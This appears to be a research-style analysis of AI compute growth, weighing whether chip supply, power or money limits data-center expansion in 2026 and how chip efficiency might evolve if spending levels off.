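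Over five years, leading-edge wafers are more likely than packaging to be the limit, and EUV machines and clean rooms will determine how fast wafer supply can grow. TSMC has shown that it can double packaging capacity in about a year. Wafer capacity has grown much more slowly, but AI chip production has so far been able to grow faster than wafer capacity because AI has taken a rising share of the wafers.

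Enverus expects growth to continue for a while, but more slowly. In its base case, AI's share of EUV exposures rises only to about 30% by 2030, and most growth comes from additional machines. AI chip production rises from about 1.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 25 gigawatts (range 18 to 35) in 2030. These figures seem to refer to the rated power of the chips alone, since the chips in Epoch AI's sales table for 2023 add up to about 1.1 gigawatts.

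Most of that growth has already happened. The 30 gigawatts of AI data centers at the end of 2025 correspond to about 12 gigawatts of rated chip power. If that total doubled during 2025, about 6 gigawatts of the chips were new. Going from 6 to 25 gigawatts in five years requires only 1.33x growth a year, or 1.25x to 1.42x across Enverus's range. Part of that growth comes from AI's rising share of EUV exposures. With a constant share, the base case would give about 1.26x a year.

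### AI 2027's forecast

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027 in April 2025. Dean's supplement to it forecasts that the world's AI compute will grow about 2.25x a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. That rate is the product of 1.35x a year from better chips and 1.65x a year from higher production.

Dean expected packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to limit chip production. He assumed that supply of both would double each year, faster than suppliers had announced. He then divided by 1.2 to allow for harder manufacturing, which gives growth of about 1.65x a year. He did not expect wafer supply to become a limit before 2028 because AI used so few wafers.

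We can check the first part of the forecast against later data. The chips in Epoch AI's sales table add up to about 5 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2024, so the total at the end of that year was probably between 6 and 7 million. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, which would bring it to about 20 million.

| | Dean's forecast | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|
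| Stock at the end of 2024 | 8.5 million | 6–7 million |
| Growth in yearly additions, 2025 over 2024 | 2.2x | 2.7x |
| Stock at the end of 2025 | 18 million | about 20 million |
| Stock at the end of 2026 | 40 million | about 50 million at the current pace |
| Stock at the end of 2027 | 100 million | about 135 million at the current pace |
| AI data-center power at the end of 2025 | 15 gigawatts | 30 gigawatts |

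The last column's estimates for 2026 and 2027 assume that additions keep growing 2.5x a year and that owners retire no chips. The 2026 figure has some independent support from Jason Li, who estimated in November 2026 that 8-bit capacity had grown 2.6x in a year. If that rate held for all of 2026, 20 million would become 52 million.

So far Dean's forecast has been a little too low. He overestimated the starting level and underestimated growth, and the two errors partly canceled. If the stock reaches about 50 million at the end of 2026, additions need to grow only about 1.4x to 1.5x in 2027 for the stock to reach the 100 million he forecast.

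The power forecast was further off. Dean expected an H100-equivalent to need about 750 watts of data-center power in 2025, while Epoch AI's figures for power and compute imply about 1,500. Some of the difference may come from how Dean and Epoch AI count cooling and other equipment.

The 2.25x rate doesn't show how fast compute would grow after spending levels off, because the same forecast has AI data-center spending rising from $400 billion in 2025 to $1 trillion in 2027. Dean's forecast for the years after 2027 is more relevant. He expects wafer limits to slow the growth of chip production to about 1.25x a year. With compute per unit of area still growing 1.35x a year, total compute output would grow about 1.69x a year. A reply to Nesov's post gives a similar long-run growth rate for chip production but a slower rate of improvement in the chips themselves.

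### Europe 2031 and the revised AI Futures forecast

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's position in AI, projects a sharper slowdown than AI 2027 did. Compute growth falls from 3.4x a year in the past to about 2.2x today and 1.25x by 2031, mainly because of limited EUV lithography capacity. The world's AI data centers would grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 in 2031.

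These rates are for power, not computing capacity. The forecast's totals are in gigawatts, and Europe 2031 links its evidence for the slowdown to Epoch AI's chart of chip power. If power grew 1.25x a year, compute would grow about 1.7x a year, because compute per watt should keep improving. Comparing the 1.25x directly with Dean's 2.25x would therefore exaggerate the disagreement.

The forecast relies on unpublished work by the AI Futures Project. In 2025 the group expected 435 gigawatts by 2030. A preview of the Europe 2031 page gives the group's revised figure as 300 gigawatts, about 30% lower. To go from 30 to 300 gigawatts in five years, power would have to grow by an average of 1.58x a year, and compute by about 2.1x, so most of the slowdown would come near the end of the decade.

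The old figure was already hard to reconcile with Dean's warning about wafers. Dean forecasts that AI data centers will need 62 gigawatts at the end of 2027, including 33 added that year. If the amount added each year then grew by 1.25x annually, the total would reach about 220 gigawatts in 2030, about half of the 435 gigawatts.

The slowdown to 1.25x in 2031 is weaker evidence than it seems. According to the preview version, Europe 2031 extended the AI Futures estimate by one year with a logistic curve, which flattens toward a maximum by design. The curve gives 373 gigawatts in 2031, 73 more than in 2030. If total capacity grew by at least 32% in 2030, it also rose by at least 73 gigawatts that year, so the forecast implies that net additions would stop growing around then. A shortage of EUV machines alone would probably not cause that, because ASML would still be adding to the number in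 use. Retirements of old chips could explain some of it.

Europe 2031 checks its forecast against the number of EUV machines. Using an estimate by Patel, it assumes there will be about 700 machines by 2031. If they made only AI chips, they could produce enough for 780–870 gigawatts from 2026 onward. If half of their capacity went to AI, the total would be 390–430 gigawatts, which is enough for the forecast.

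Half is a generous assumption. The forecast adds about 343 gigawatts to the 30 already in use, which would take 39–44% of all EUV capacity over the period, even with no retirements. Enverus estimates that AI's share was only 20–25% in 2025 and expects it to be about 30% in 2030. If the share were 30% throughout, the machines could add only 234–261 gigawatts. AI companies may well outbid other buyers and take more than Enverus expects, but then some of the growth through 2031 would again come from a rising share, and the rate after 2031 would be lower.

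### What a chip-supply limit would allow

To make the estimates easier to compare, the table takes the growth in chip production from each, before any improvement in the chips, and multiplies it by 1.35x to account for better chips. Enverus and Europe 2031 measure production in watts, for which the multiplier would be 1.34x to 1.4x, so using 1.35x makes little difference.

| Case | Growth in production before better chips, yearly | Growth in compute, yearly |
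|---|---|---|
| No growth in production | 1.00x | 1.35x |
| Wafer capacity grows 15%, AI's share constant | 1.15x | 1.55x |
| Dean, after 2027 | 1.25x | 1.69x |
| Europe 2031, in 2031 (installed compute) | 1.25x | 1.69x |
| Enverus, 2025–2030 | 1.33x | 1.80x |
| Dean, 2025–2027 | 1.65x | 2.23x |
| Chips sold since 2024 | 1.85x | 2.5x |

If chip supply is the limit, growth of 2x or a little more seems likely for the next two years, because suppliers are still expanding packaging and memory quickly and can still shift wafers from other products to AI chips. Around 2030, 1.5x to 1.8x is more plausible. The estimates for that period are not independent, because Europe 2031 uses the AI Futures Project's work. They also all assume that demand for AI chips stays strong enough for suppliers to keep building.

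A spending plateau would weaken that assumption and could also end the chip shortage. In the earlier example, buyers could afford 30% more chips than factories made, and output growing 2.5x a year closed that gap in six months. Closing it would take about two years if output grew 1.69x a year, and more than six years at 1.55x.

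## Which limit binds in 2026?

Chip supply, especially of memory, is the most likely limit on the world's AI compute in 2026, judging by which input is scarce and expensive while the others sit partly idle. Power is a close second, and for some companies it is the tighter limit. Money limits companies with weak finances, but not yet the industry as a whole.

### How to recognize the binding limit

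Idle inputs are the clearest sign of which limit binds. Chips kept in storage for lack of electricity would suggest that power is the limit, while data-center halls with power but no chips would suggest that it is chip supply. If buyers canceled orders even though they could get both chips and power, money would be the limit.

It is harder to tell from high prices which limit binds, because memory, gas turbines and rented chips have all become more expensive. Chip rents are the least informative because the rent on an H100 covers the chip, the building and the electricity, and a shortage of any of them raises it.

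Idle chips can mislead too, because installing them takes time. Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 interview, mentions cloud companies that need six months to get new GPUs running. Suppose the total number of chips sold grows 2.5x a year and each chip takes three months to go into service. The share of all chips still waiting is then

1 − 2.5^(−0.25) = 0.20,

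or a fifth, even if power is plentiful. With a six-month delay it is 37%. Idle chips point to a power shortage only if they wait longer than installation normally takes.

Epoch AI's data can't show how many chips are idle worldwide, because its worldwide power figure assumes that every chip sold is running. Its database of individual sites covers only an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. Most of the evidence is therefore indirect, such as refused orders, the prices of particular parts and statements by executives.

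### Money

The biggest buyers are running short of cash. In June 2026, Epoch AI compared capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in before investment. Since the second quarter of 2023, spending had grown about 70% a year and cash flow about 23%. If those trends continued, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, though it could happen as early as the second quarter or as late as the fourth, depending on where the cash-flow trend starts.

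Oracle was already spending more than its operations brought in, and Amazon was about to. Alphabet would reach that point in early 2027 and Meta in the third quarter of that year, but Microsoft would not until the third quarter of 2028.

The forecast for the group was about right. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports that combined spending had begun to exceed cash flow by the second quarter. In the Reuters figures for the first nine months of 2026, spending was about 3% higher than cash flow.

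Falling cash flow doesn't make money the binding limit, because the companies can still raise funds. Alphabet has raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder, and Amazon has sold bonds. Companies also kept expanding their spending plans as their cash ran down. The Next Web (2026) reports that Amazon's free cash flow, the amount left after capital spending, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year. Wall Street's forecast of AI capital spending in 2026 still rose from roughly $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July.

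AI developers with much less revenue have also been able to borrow. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt for Anthropic's data centers and chips. Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue when it announced the project in November 2025. About $15.2 billion of the debt pays for five data centers. The other $34.5 billion buys more than a gigawatt of Google TPUs. Anthropic leases the TPUs for five years from a company created to own them, and the lease payments go to the lenders.

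Broadcom, which benefits from selling the systems, guarantees $30 billion of the chip debt, up to a reported maximum loss of $29 billion. Lenders supplied the remaining $4.5 billion without a guarantee, at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest guaranteed portion. That rate is high, but it doesn't suggest lenders have run out of money.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to limit compute growth in the near term. This seems right for 2026, but the deal is weaker evidence about later years, because most of the chip debt depends on Broadcom's guarantee and Broadcom can't guarantee unlimited amounts. Broadcom and its partners hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts of similar systems through 2028. At the price of the first deal, 20 gigawatts would cost about $690 billion, not counting the buildings.

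The five large companies would also need much more outside money if current trends continued. At the pace of the first nine months, they will spend about $740 billion in 2026 and generate about $725 billion in cash flow. Another year of 70% growth in spending and 23% growth in cash flow would leave a gap of about $370 billion between the two, more than four times what Alphabet raised. Money isn't the limit now, but it could become the limit soon.

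### Chips

The most detailed case that chips are the limit is *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It argues that power was the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025, but that chip production has become the tightest in 2026.

TSMC's order book supports this. Its 3-nanometer production lines ran at around 70% of capacity in early 2025. Since late 2025 they have run near or above 100%, partly because TSMC has delayed maintenance. Customers have booked its 2-nanometer capacity through 2028, and booked all of a planned fourth factory in Arizona before construction began. TSMC reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity.

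According to Patel, TSMC has not raised its prices to match the shortage, so it affects customers mainly through refused orders. Memory makers have raised their prices. CNAS reports that some DRAM prices rose more than 600% in 2025, and contract prices kept climbing steeply in 2026. These increases are probably the best evidence that chip supply is the limit, because AI now accounts for most DRAM demand. If accelerators were piling up for lack of electricity, their makers would need less memory and its price should fall.

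The shortage goes back to 2023 and 2024, when TSMC and the main memory makers invested less than in 2022, although ChatGPT had already set off a surge in AI spending. They had overbuilt after the pandemic, when worried customers placed duplicate orders. TSMC's chief executive said in November 2025 that demand was about three times what the company could produce, but customers may be ordering too much again, and some of that demand could disappear once supply improves.

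CNAS also lists 16 statements by executives between October 2025 and April 2026, but they support its conclusion less clearly than the order book does. Seven mention only a general shortage of compute, capacity or supply, which could equally reflect a shortage of power. The other nine mention chips, memory or factories; four of these come from suppliers and five from OpenAI and xAI. None of the statements from Microsoft, Google, Amazon or Meta identifies chips as the problem.

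Rents for old chips also suggest that new chips are scarce. Patel estimates that an H100 costs about $1.40 an hour to own and run over five years. He has seen AI companies agree to rent them for two to three more years at up to $2.40 an hour. If buyers could get as many new chips as they wanted, he argues, competition from newer Blackwell chips would push the rent down to about $1 an hour in 2026.

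The long contracts fit a chip shortage better than a power shortage, though either could raise the rent. An owner short of electricity would want to replace H100s soon, because Rubin delivers about three times as much compute from the same power. Committing the old chips for several more years makes more sense if new ones are hard to get. Meta has likewise decided to keep some older data centers longer because it can't buy new servers fast enough to meet demand.

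CNAS takes much of its data on wafers, memory and rents from SemiAnalysis, Patel's company, so the two sources are not independent. CNAS also uses the shortage to argue against selling chips to China, which gives it a reason to emphasize how severe it is. Still, the refused orders and memory prices don't depend on either source's interpretation.

The shortage seems to have continued since CNAS published in May. TSMC's chief executive said in April that supply would not meet demand until 2027. Epoch AI's guide to AI chips, updated in November 2026, still describes demand as outstripping supply.

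### Power

A month after CNAS, the Taiwanese technology publication DIGITIMES reached the opposite conclusion in *Power, not chips, is now the binding constraint for AI data centers*. The article cites more than 2,500 gigawatts of energy and large-load projects waiting for grid connections, and waits of up to five years for gas turbines. Nvidia's sustainability report calls energy "the limiter".

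These facts show that power takes a long time to arrive, but they don't show that chips are idle. The queue is more than 80 times the power capacity of all the world's AI data centers at the end of 2025. It also includes solar farms, wind farms and batteries waiting to supply electricity, so it doesn't measure unmet demand from data centers.

DIGITIMES also sets a stricter standard than CNAS: power must arrive on time and be carbon-free around the clock. A company willing to burn gas has more options. Fuel cells could partly relieve the turbine shortage, since DIGITIMES says suppliers can install them within months. Oracle plans to use 2.45 gigawatts of them at a single project.

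Power is nevertheless a serious constraint. Microsoft still named energy as its main concern in late 2025, according to CNAS. Patel says data-center delays have kept several cloud companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google, from delivering all the capacity they promised.

CNAS points out that companies order fewer chips when they expect to lack power, so chipmakers have less reason to expand. Some of the chip shortage in 2026 may therefore be a delayed effect of the power shortage in 2024 and 2025.

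### Why studies rank the limits differently

Much of the disagreement disappears once we look at what each source measures and which year it has in mind.

| Source | What it considers | Tightest limit |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Largest possible training run in 2030 | Power, then chips |
| Pilz and colleagues, 2025 | Leading AI supercomputer in 2030 | Power |
| Patel, March 2026 | AI compute from 2026 to 2030 | Chips, and later EUV machines |
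| CNAS, May 2026 | New compute for American companies in 2026 | Chips |
| DIGITIMES, June 2026 | Timely, carbon-free power for new data centers | Power |

#### Epoch AI's 2024 ranking

In its study of whether scaling could continue through 2030, Epoch AI expected power to bind first and chip production second. It expected American AI data centers to have about 30 gigawatts in 2030. One company might control a third of that and devote 80% of its share to a training run, giving the run about 8 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimated that chip production could supply a single training run with about 100 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 20 million to 400 million.

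The power estimate now looks far too low, since the United States probably already had about 22 gigawatts at the end of 2025. If the recent trend took that to 100 gigawatts in 2030, one training run could use about 26 gigawatts on the study's assumptions. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need 6 gigawatts by the study's calculation, so 26 gigawatts would support about 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the same as the study's estimate for chips.

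With 50 gigawatts in 2030, power would support only about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP and would still bind first. The ranking for 2030 therefore depends mostly on how fast American power supply grows. Epoch AI's later report, *AI in 2030*, argues that current trends can continue. Its possible reasons for a slowdown include shortages of chips or energy, which it lists together, as well as investor sentiment and regulation.

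#### One machine or the whole world

Power matters more in the forecast by Pilz and colleagues because it covers the largest single machine. They forecast that the leading system in June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. The chips should be available, since Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone. But 9 gigawatts is about four times the planned IT power of Microsoft's Fairwater, the largest data center under construction.

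Those chips could easily run at many smaller sites. Power can therefore limit the size of the largest machine even when chip production limits the world's total compute.

#### Patel's argument from lead times

Patel ranks the limits by how long each takes to expand. The bottleneck was packaging a few years ago, then power and data centers, and is now chips again. He says a chip factory takes two to three years to build, while a data center takes less than a year. Amazon has built some data centers in eight months. Phone and PC makers also have little capacity left to give up to AI.

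Patel expects ASML's production of EUV machines to be the limit by 2028 or 2029. He estimates that making a gigawatt's worth of Rubin chips each year takes about 3.5 machines. The roughly 700 machines he expects in 2030 could then make chips for 200 gigawatts a year if they made nothing else. With 30% of that capacity, AI would get chips for about 60 gigawatts a year. Patel thinks many kinds of generators could together supply hundreds of gigawatts of power by the end of the decade.

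His comparison of building times is convincing for ordinary data centers but less so for the largest ones. In 2025, Epoch AI noted that Meta's Hyperion, a site of more than 1.5 gigawatts, would take four to five years to build, longer than a chip factory.

Labor could also slow construction, as Patel acknowledges. OpenAI's 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene employed about 5,000 people at its peak. At that rate, building 100 gigawatts at once would require more than 400,000 workers. Patel expects factories in Asia to make larger parts of each data center in advance, so that sites would need fewer workers.

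### Why companies face different limits

A company is usually short of whatever it ordered too late, so companies can face different limits in the same year. Google is short of its own chips, called TPUs. It has reserved land with power connections and paid deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029, but it realized only late in 2025 how many TPUs it would need. TSMC then offered it just 5–10% more for 2026, according to Patel. He says Google now fills some of its data centers with Nvidia GPUs because it can't get enough TPUs. This is close to the sign of a chip shortage described above, where data halls have power but no chips yet.

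OpenAI has faced all three limits. According to Patel, suppliers refused to sign deals with it for four months because they doubted it could pay, then changed their minds after it raised $110 billion. In February 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the bottleneck was chips "again". In March, its chief operating officer said the bottleneck was memory and had been power in the past.

Anthropic ran short of compute more because it was cautious about spending than because it lacked money. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) explains that companies have to buy capacity before they know how much customers will use. Anthropic ordered less than OpenAI to avoid the risk of bankruptcy. Then demand grew faster than expected, and paying customers ran into usage limits and outages. Patel says Anthropic had to turn to less established suppliers and pay more for capacity at short notice.

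Smaller cloud companies are more likely to be limited by funding. In an article about a panel with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, The Information describes capital rather than compute as the main bottleneck. A gigawatt of capacity can cost up to $50 billion, and these companies don't have an advertising or software business to pay for it. Cloud providers have a commercial interest in emphasizing financing, though, since they are looking for investors.

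These cases are compatible with a worldwide chip shortage. If Microsoft can't power some of its chips, or a small cloud company can't afford any, another buyer can take the chips. The world's total compute falls only if no other buyer has the money and power to use them. Competition for memory and wafers in 2026 suggests that buyers with both are easy to find.

### The United States and China

About 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States, according to Epoch AI, so whatever limits American growth largely limits the world's. American companies are short of both chips and power, but they can place chips in other countries if domestic power arrives too slowly. Patel says data centers are going up much faster in Australia, Malaysia, Indonesia and India. CNAS warns that restricting chip exports to allies could make the supply of powered data centers the limit again,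 because companies would lose access to sites abroad.

In China, chips are clearly the main limit. The country has about 10% of the compute sold since 2022, including chips it made itself. Power is much easier to get than in the United States. In 2024 alone, China added about 14 times the generating capacity that all the world's AI data centers needed at the end of 2025.

Export controls restrict China's chip supply by limiting purchases from Nvidia and keeping advanced manufacturing equipment out of Chinese factories. The Council on Foreign Relations says that this has left SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, stuck at 7-nanometer technology. The Hudson Institute cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, about 1–2% of the 6.89 million from American companies.

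Estimates of Huawei's output vary, but all are far below American output. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* puts the computing capacity of 750,000 new Huawei chips at less than 1% of American production. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of xAI's Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI.

Chinese companies also have less money. Brookings cites both limited capital and export controls as reasons Chinese AI labs lack compute. Alibaba plans to invest just over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. But more money would not help much while Chinese companies can't buy the chips they want.

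Allowing more exports would ease China's shortage without adding much to the world's compute, because the exported chips would use manufacturing capacity that other buyers also want. In January 2026, CNAS's *Selling H200s to China Erodes Main U.S. Advantage* reported an estimate that access to Nvidia's H200 would let China buy twice as much compute as it could make itself. When sales of the H200 stalled in March, Nvidia moved its reserved capacity at TSMC to Rubin chips for American customers.

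## Would the efficiency gains continue if spending stopped rising?

Compute per dollar and per watt would probably keep improving for several years after spending leveled off, because research that chip companies have already paid for takes years to reach products. Later gains would depend on whether chips improve as time passes or as more of them are made. The trends of 49% a year per dollar and 40% per watt don't directly show which, because chip sales were multiplying over the same period.

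### Two models of progress

Moore's law originally described the number of transistors on a chip, which doubled about every two years. In its generalized form, a technology's cost falls exponentially with time. Under Wright's law, cost instead falls by the same percentage with each doubling of the total amount ever produced. The price of Ford's Model T followed Wright's law quite well for a time, according to *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010).

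If Moore's law holds, a spending plateau doesn't affect the rate of improvement. Compute per dollar keeps growing 1.49x a year, so a fixed budget adds 1.49x as much compute each year as it did the year before. Under Wright's law, the plateau also slows improvement, because experience builds up more slowly.

To see by how much, let K be installed compute and S the constant yearly spending. If owners retire no chips, K is also the total ever produced. Suppose compute per dollar is c × K^b, where c is a constant and b measures how strongly experience matters. Compute then grows at the rate

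dK/dt = S × c × K^b.

When b is below 1, the solution is

K = (K₀^(1−b) + (1−b) × S × c × t)^(1/(1−b)),

where K₀ is the compute installed when the plateau starts. After many years K is roughly proportional to t^(1/(1−b)), a power of time, and its yearly growth rate is close to 1 ÷ ((1−b) × t). That rate falls toward zero. If b were exactly 1, compute would grow exponentially even on a flat budget.

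Recent trends give a rough value for b. If compute per dollar rises 1.49x while the total produced rises 2.5x, then 2.5^b = 1.49 and b is about 0.44. The table uses this value for each year and starts from the earlier example, in which the latest year's additions make up 60% of installed compute.

| Year of the plateau | Growth of yearly additions, Moore's law | Growth of yearly additions, Wright's law | Installed compute relative to the start, Moore's law | Installed compute relative to the start, Wright's law |
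|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.49x | 1.49x | 1.9x | 1.9x |
| 2 | 1.49x | 1.32x | 3.2x | 3.1x |
| 3 | 1.49x | 1.23x | 5.2x | 4.5x |
| 5 | 1.49x | 1.15x | 13x | 8.2x |
| 10 | 1.49x | 1.08x | 98x | 22x |
| 20 | 1.49x | 1.04x | 5,300x | 66x |

The two models give similar projections for the first two or three years, but the projections differ by a factor of more than four after ten years and by a factor of 80 after 20. Retiring old hardware would make the slowdown under Wright's law sharper, because installed compute would then grow little faster than yearly additions do.

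Slow growth in spending also matters more under Wright's law than under Moore's law. If real spending rose 3% a year, compute growth under Wright's law would eventually settle at about 5% a year instead of falling to zero. Under Moore's law, the same spending growth would only raise compute growth from 1.49x to 1.53x a year.

Experience should arguably be counted in dollars spent or chips made, since a factory doesn't necessarily learn more from making a faster chip. Counting dollars makes no difference in the long run, because once b is refitted to the past growth in spending, compute again grows as the same power of time. Including the whole chip industry's experience matters much more. AI chips used only about 12% of leading-edge wafers in 2025, so factories would keep gaining experience from phone and PC chips while AI spending was flat.

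### Why past data don't settle it

When production grows exponentially, Wright's law looks just like Moore's law. If K grows as e^(gt), then K^b grows as e^(bgt), which is also exponential in time. Only a change in production's growth rate can distinguish the two laws, and technologies with long, steady growth provide few such changes.

Tests on many technologies show little difference in accuracy between Wright's law and Moore's law. Nagy and colleagues (2013), quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), found that Wright's law "produces the best forecasts, but Moore's law is not far behind". *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and the two laws usually erred in the same direction and by a similar amount. Wright's law did a little better at the longest horizons, but the study had few forecasts that long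 and put little weight on the result.

AI chip production did change sharply in 2023, when quarterly additions grew about sixfold, yet performance per dollar improved only about 6% a year until mid-2024. If experience lowered costs immediately, that surge should have brought a large improvement. The slow progress doesn't rule out Wright's law, because experience may take years to affect new designs and Nvidia may have kept some of the savings as profit.

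Ordinary processors are another reason to doubt the pure form of Wright's law. Their performance per dollar rose about 35% a year, according to a 2019 AI Impacts estimate. With an exponent b of 0.44, Wright's law would have required spending on processors to grow almost 50% a year, far faster than it did over the long run. The exponent can differ between technologies, so this is suggestive at best.

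A mixture of the two models seems more likely than either extreme. Suppose half of the recent improvement, counted in doublings, came from time and half from experience. On a flat budget, compute growth would fall from 1.49x a year and level off at about 1.29x.

Even if efficiency improved with time regardless of spending, forecasts would still be very uncertain. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) modeled Moore's law as a random walk with drift and tested the model on 53 technologies. In such a model, each year brings an average improvement plus a random surprise, and later years don't make up for a bad one. If one chip generation disappointed, compute per dollar would probably stay below the old trend line even if its growth rate recovered.

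### Who pays for chip research

A commenter under *Slowdown After 2028* objects more directly to the time-based model, arguing that maintaining the pace of hardware improvement may require exponentially more money and researchers. Chip companies fund that research from sales. If spending on chips stopped rising, their research budgets would level off too, and the commenter expects gains to "drop to near zero".

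That conclusion is probably too strong, because research spending would stop growing but remain high. Buyers spent about five times as much on AI chips in 2025 as in 2023, so if research kept the same share of sales, its yearly funding would stay at about five times its 2023 level. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, steady funding produces gains that shrink gradually, much like those in the Wright's law columns of the table.

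Some kinds of research would suffer more than others. Sales of phone and PC chips help fund the development of smaller transistors, so that work would continue even without growth in AI. Research on high-bandwidth memory, advanced packaging and accelerator design depends almost entirely on AI customers. A price war would make the problem worse. Buyers would immediately get more compute for their money, but lower profit margins would leave Nvidia and its competitors with less to spend on the next generation.

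The main reply is that semiconductor advances take many years, so the spending boom of the 2020s has not yet had its full effect on efficiency. Another commenter expects unusually fast gains in compute per dollar before 2030 as the extra research takes effect. If experience takes five years to affect products, compute per dollar would keep rising 1.49x a year for the first five years of a plateau and more slowly after that. Installed compute would grow 13-fold in those five years instead of 8.2-fold.

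The delay therefore matters a lot for growth in the early 2030s but can't sustain it through the 2040s. According to the reply, experience may also never have been a major cause of chip progress. If so, the boom would add less to later progress, and its end would slow progress less.

### Where the gains came from

Chips have improved in several ways, some of which have less room left to improve than others. Rahman (2024) reports in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that the speed of AI chips on 16-bit numbers has risen 36% a year. Rahman attributes the trend to higher transistor counts, better manufacturing and designs specialized for AI. Shorter number formats and tensor cores added further gains.

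A commenter on Nesov's post estimates that, with the number format held constant, the 1.35x yearly growth in compute per unit of chip area splits into about 1.25x from transistor density and 1.1x from Nvidia's chip design. Heffernan, in *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, gives density a smaller role and credits tensor cores, lower precision and specialization for the faster growth of Nvidia's data-center chips. Much of the disagreement probably comes from Heffernan counting gains from format changes, which the commenter excludes.

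#### Lower precision

The gains from lower-precision numbers will run out first. Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware* describes developers moving to lower-precision formats as chips optimized for them became available. The electronics website ALLPCB reports, from limited data, that 16-bit operations on tensor cores are roughly ten times as fast as 32-bit ones. Halving the number of bits would account for a factor of about two, so most of the speedup came from the tensor cores.

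Some chips now support 4-bit arithmetic. Only two more halvings are possible before each number is a single bit, and models may perform poorly before then. Running out of shorter formats wouldn't directly lower the 49% trend, because Epoch AI's measure doesn't count gains from using fewer bits. But developers would lose those additional gains.

#### Transistor density and chip design

Transistor density has more room to grow, but progress may slow. A 2022 industry roadmap projected that the spacing between transistor gates would shrink from 48 nanometers to 38 by 2037. If the other dimension shrank by the same proportion, density would rise 1.6-fold over 15 years, or about 3% a year. Chipmakers could do better by stacking transistors on top of each other, and the roadmap may be too pessimistic. The commenter expects density to grow 10% to 20% a year.

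Design gains have a limit too. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that a simple 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800 transistors. An H100 has about 148,000 for each 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle. Even if only a third of those transistors are there for 16-bit operations, the chip uses about ten times the minimum. Removing all of that overhead would take about 24 years if designs improved by 1.1x a year. Designers can't remove all of it, because a working chip needs control logic, and more specialized chips can do fewer kinds of work.

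Overall, the commenter expects compute per unit of area to grow about 1.25x a year through 2045 if nobody develops human-level AI before then. Compute per dollar would grow faster, at about 1.4x a year, partly because Nvidia's falling margin would give buyers four times as much chip area per dollar. According to a reply, however, the margin is only about a quarter of the cost of a data center, well below the 60% upper bound mentioned earlier in the discussion. Eliminating it would raise compute per dollar by a factor of only 1.33, and only once. With that correction, the commenter's other assumptions imply that compute per dollar for whole data centers would grow about 1.33x a year.

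### The physical limit on energy efficiency

Nearly all current processors use CMOS, a technology in which transistors switch electrical charge on and off. Ho and colleagues estimated the best energy efficiency that CMOS could reach. They started from Landauer's principle, a physical limit under which erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. A practical transistor needs at least ten times that much energy to hold a bit reliably.

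Transistors aren't the only source of heat. A chip also has to charge the tiny wires between them, and these may already use more energy than the transistors do. The model adds the two:

energy per operation = N × Q + N × C × L × V².

N is the number of times transistors switch per operation, with one wire charged each time, and Q is the heat from each switch. C is the wires' capacitance per unit of length, L is their average length and V is the voltage. Ho and colleagues left out leakage, the current that flows when a transistor is off, because they found it would probably be negligible near the limit.

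Several of these inputs are very uncertain. N ranges from 30 to 3,000 and L from 12.5 to 190 nanometers, so the researchers sampled many combinations. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. If the energy needed for multiplication rises with the square of the number of bits, this is equivalent to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule. An H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹² per joule, so the estimated limit is roughly 200 times higher.

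Nvidia's Rubin systems may already use up a factor of 3.3 of the possible improvement, based on Bernstein's estimate of compute per gigawatt. That would leave roughly 60-fold, which would take until around 2038, or about 12 years, at 1.4x a year. One standard deviation in the estimate of the limit is a factor of five in either direction, which would move the date to as early as 2034 or as late as 2043. Progress would probably slow before reaching the limit, since designers would use up the easier gains first.

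The limit may be closer for tasks that constantly fetch data, because the estimate mainly covers wires within the arithmetic circuits and leaves out access to external memory. Reading a single bit from DRAM takes about 5 picojoules, while a whole 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules. These tasks would therefore benefit much less from perfect arithmetic circuits.

Technologies that the calculation excludes could go beyond the limit. They include optical connections, analog computing, chips that combine memory with logic, and reversible computing, which would recover most of the energy that today's transistors lose as heat. It would be risky to base a forecast on reversible computing, which would require a substantial redesign of the hardware, or to assume that CMOS will remain the only option for 20 years.

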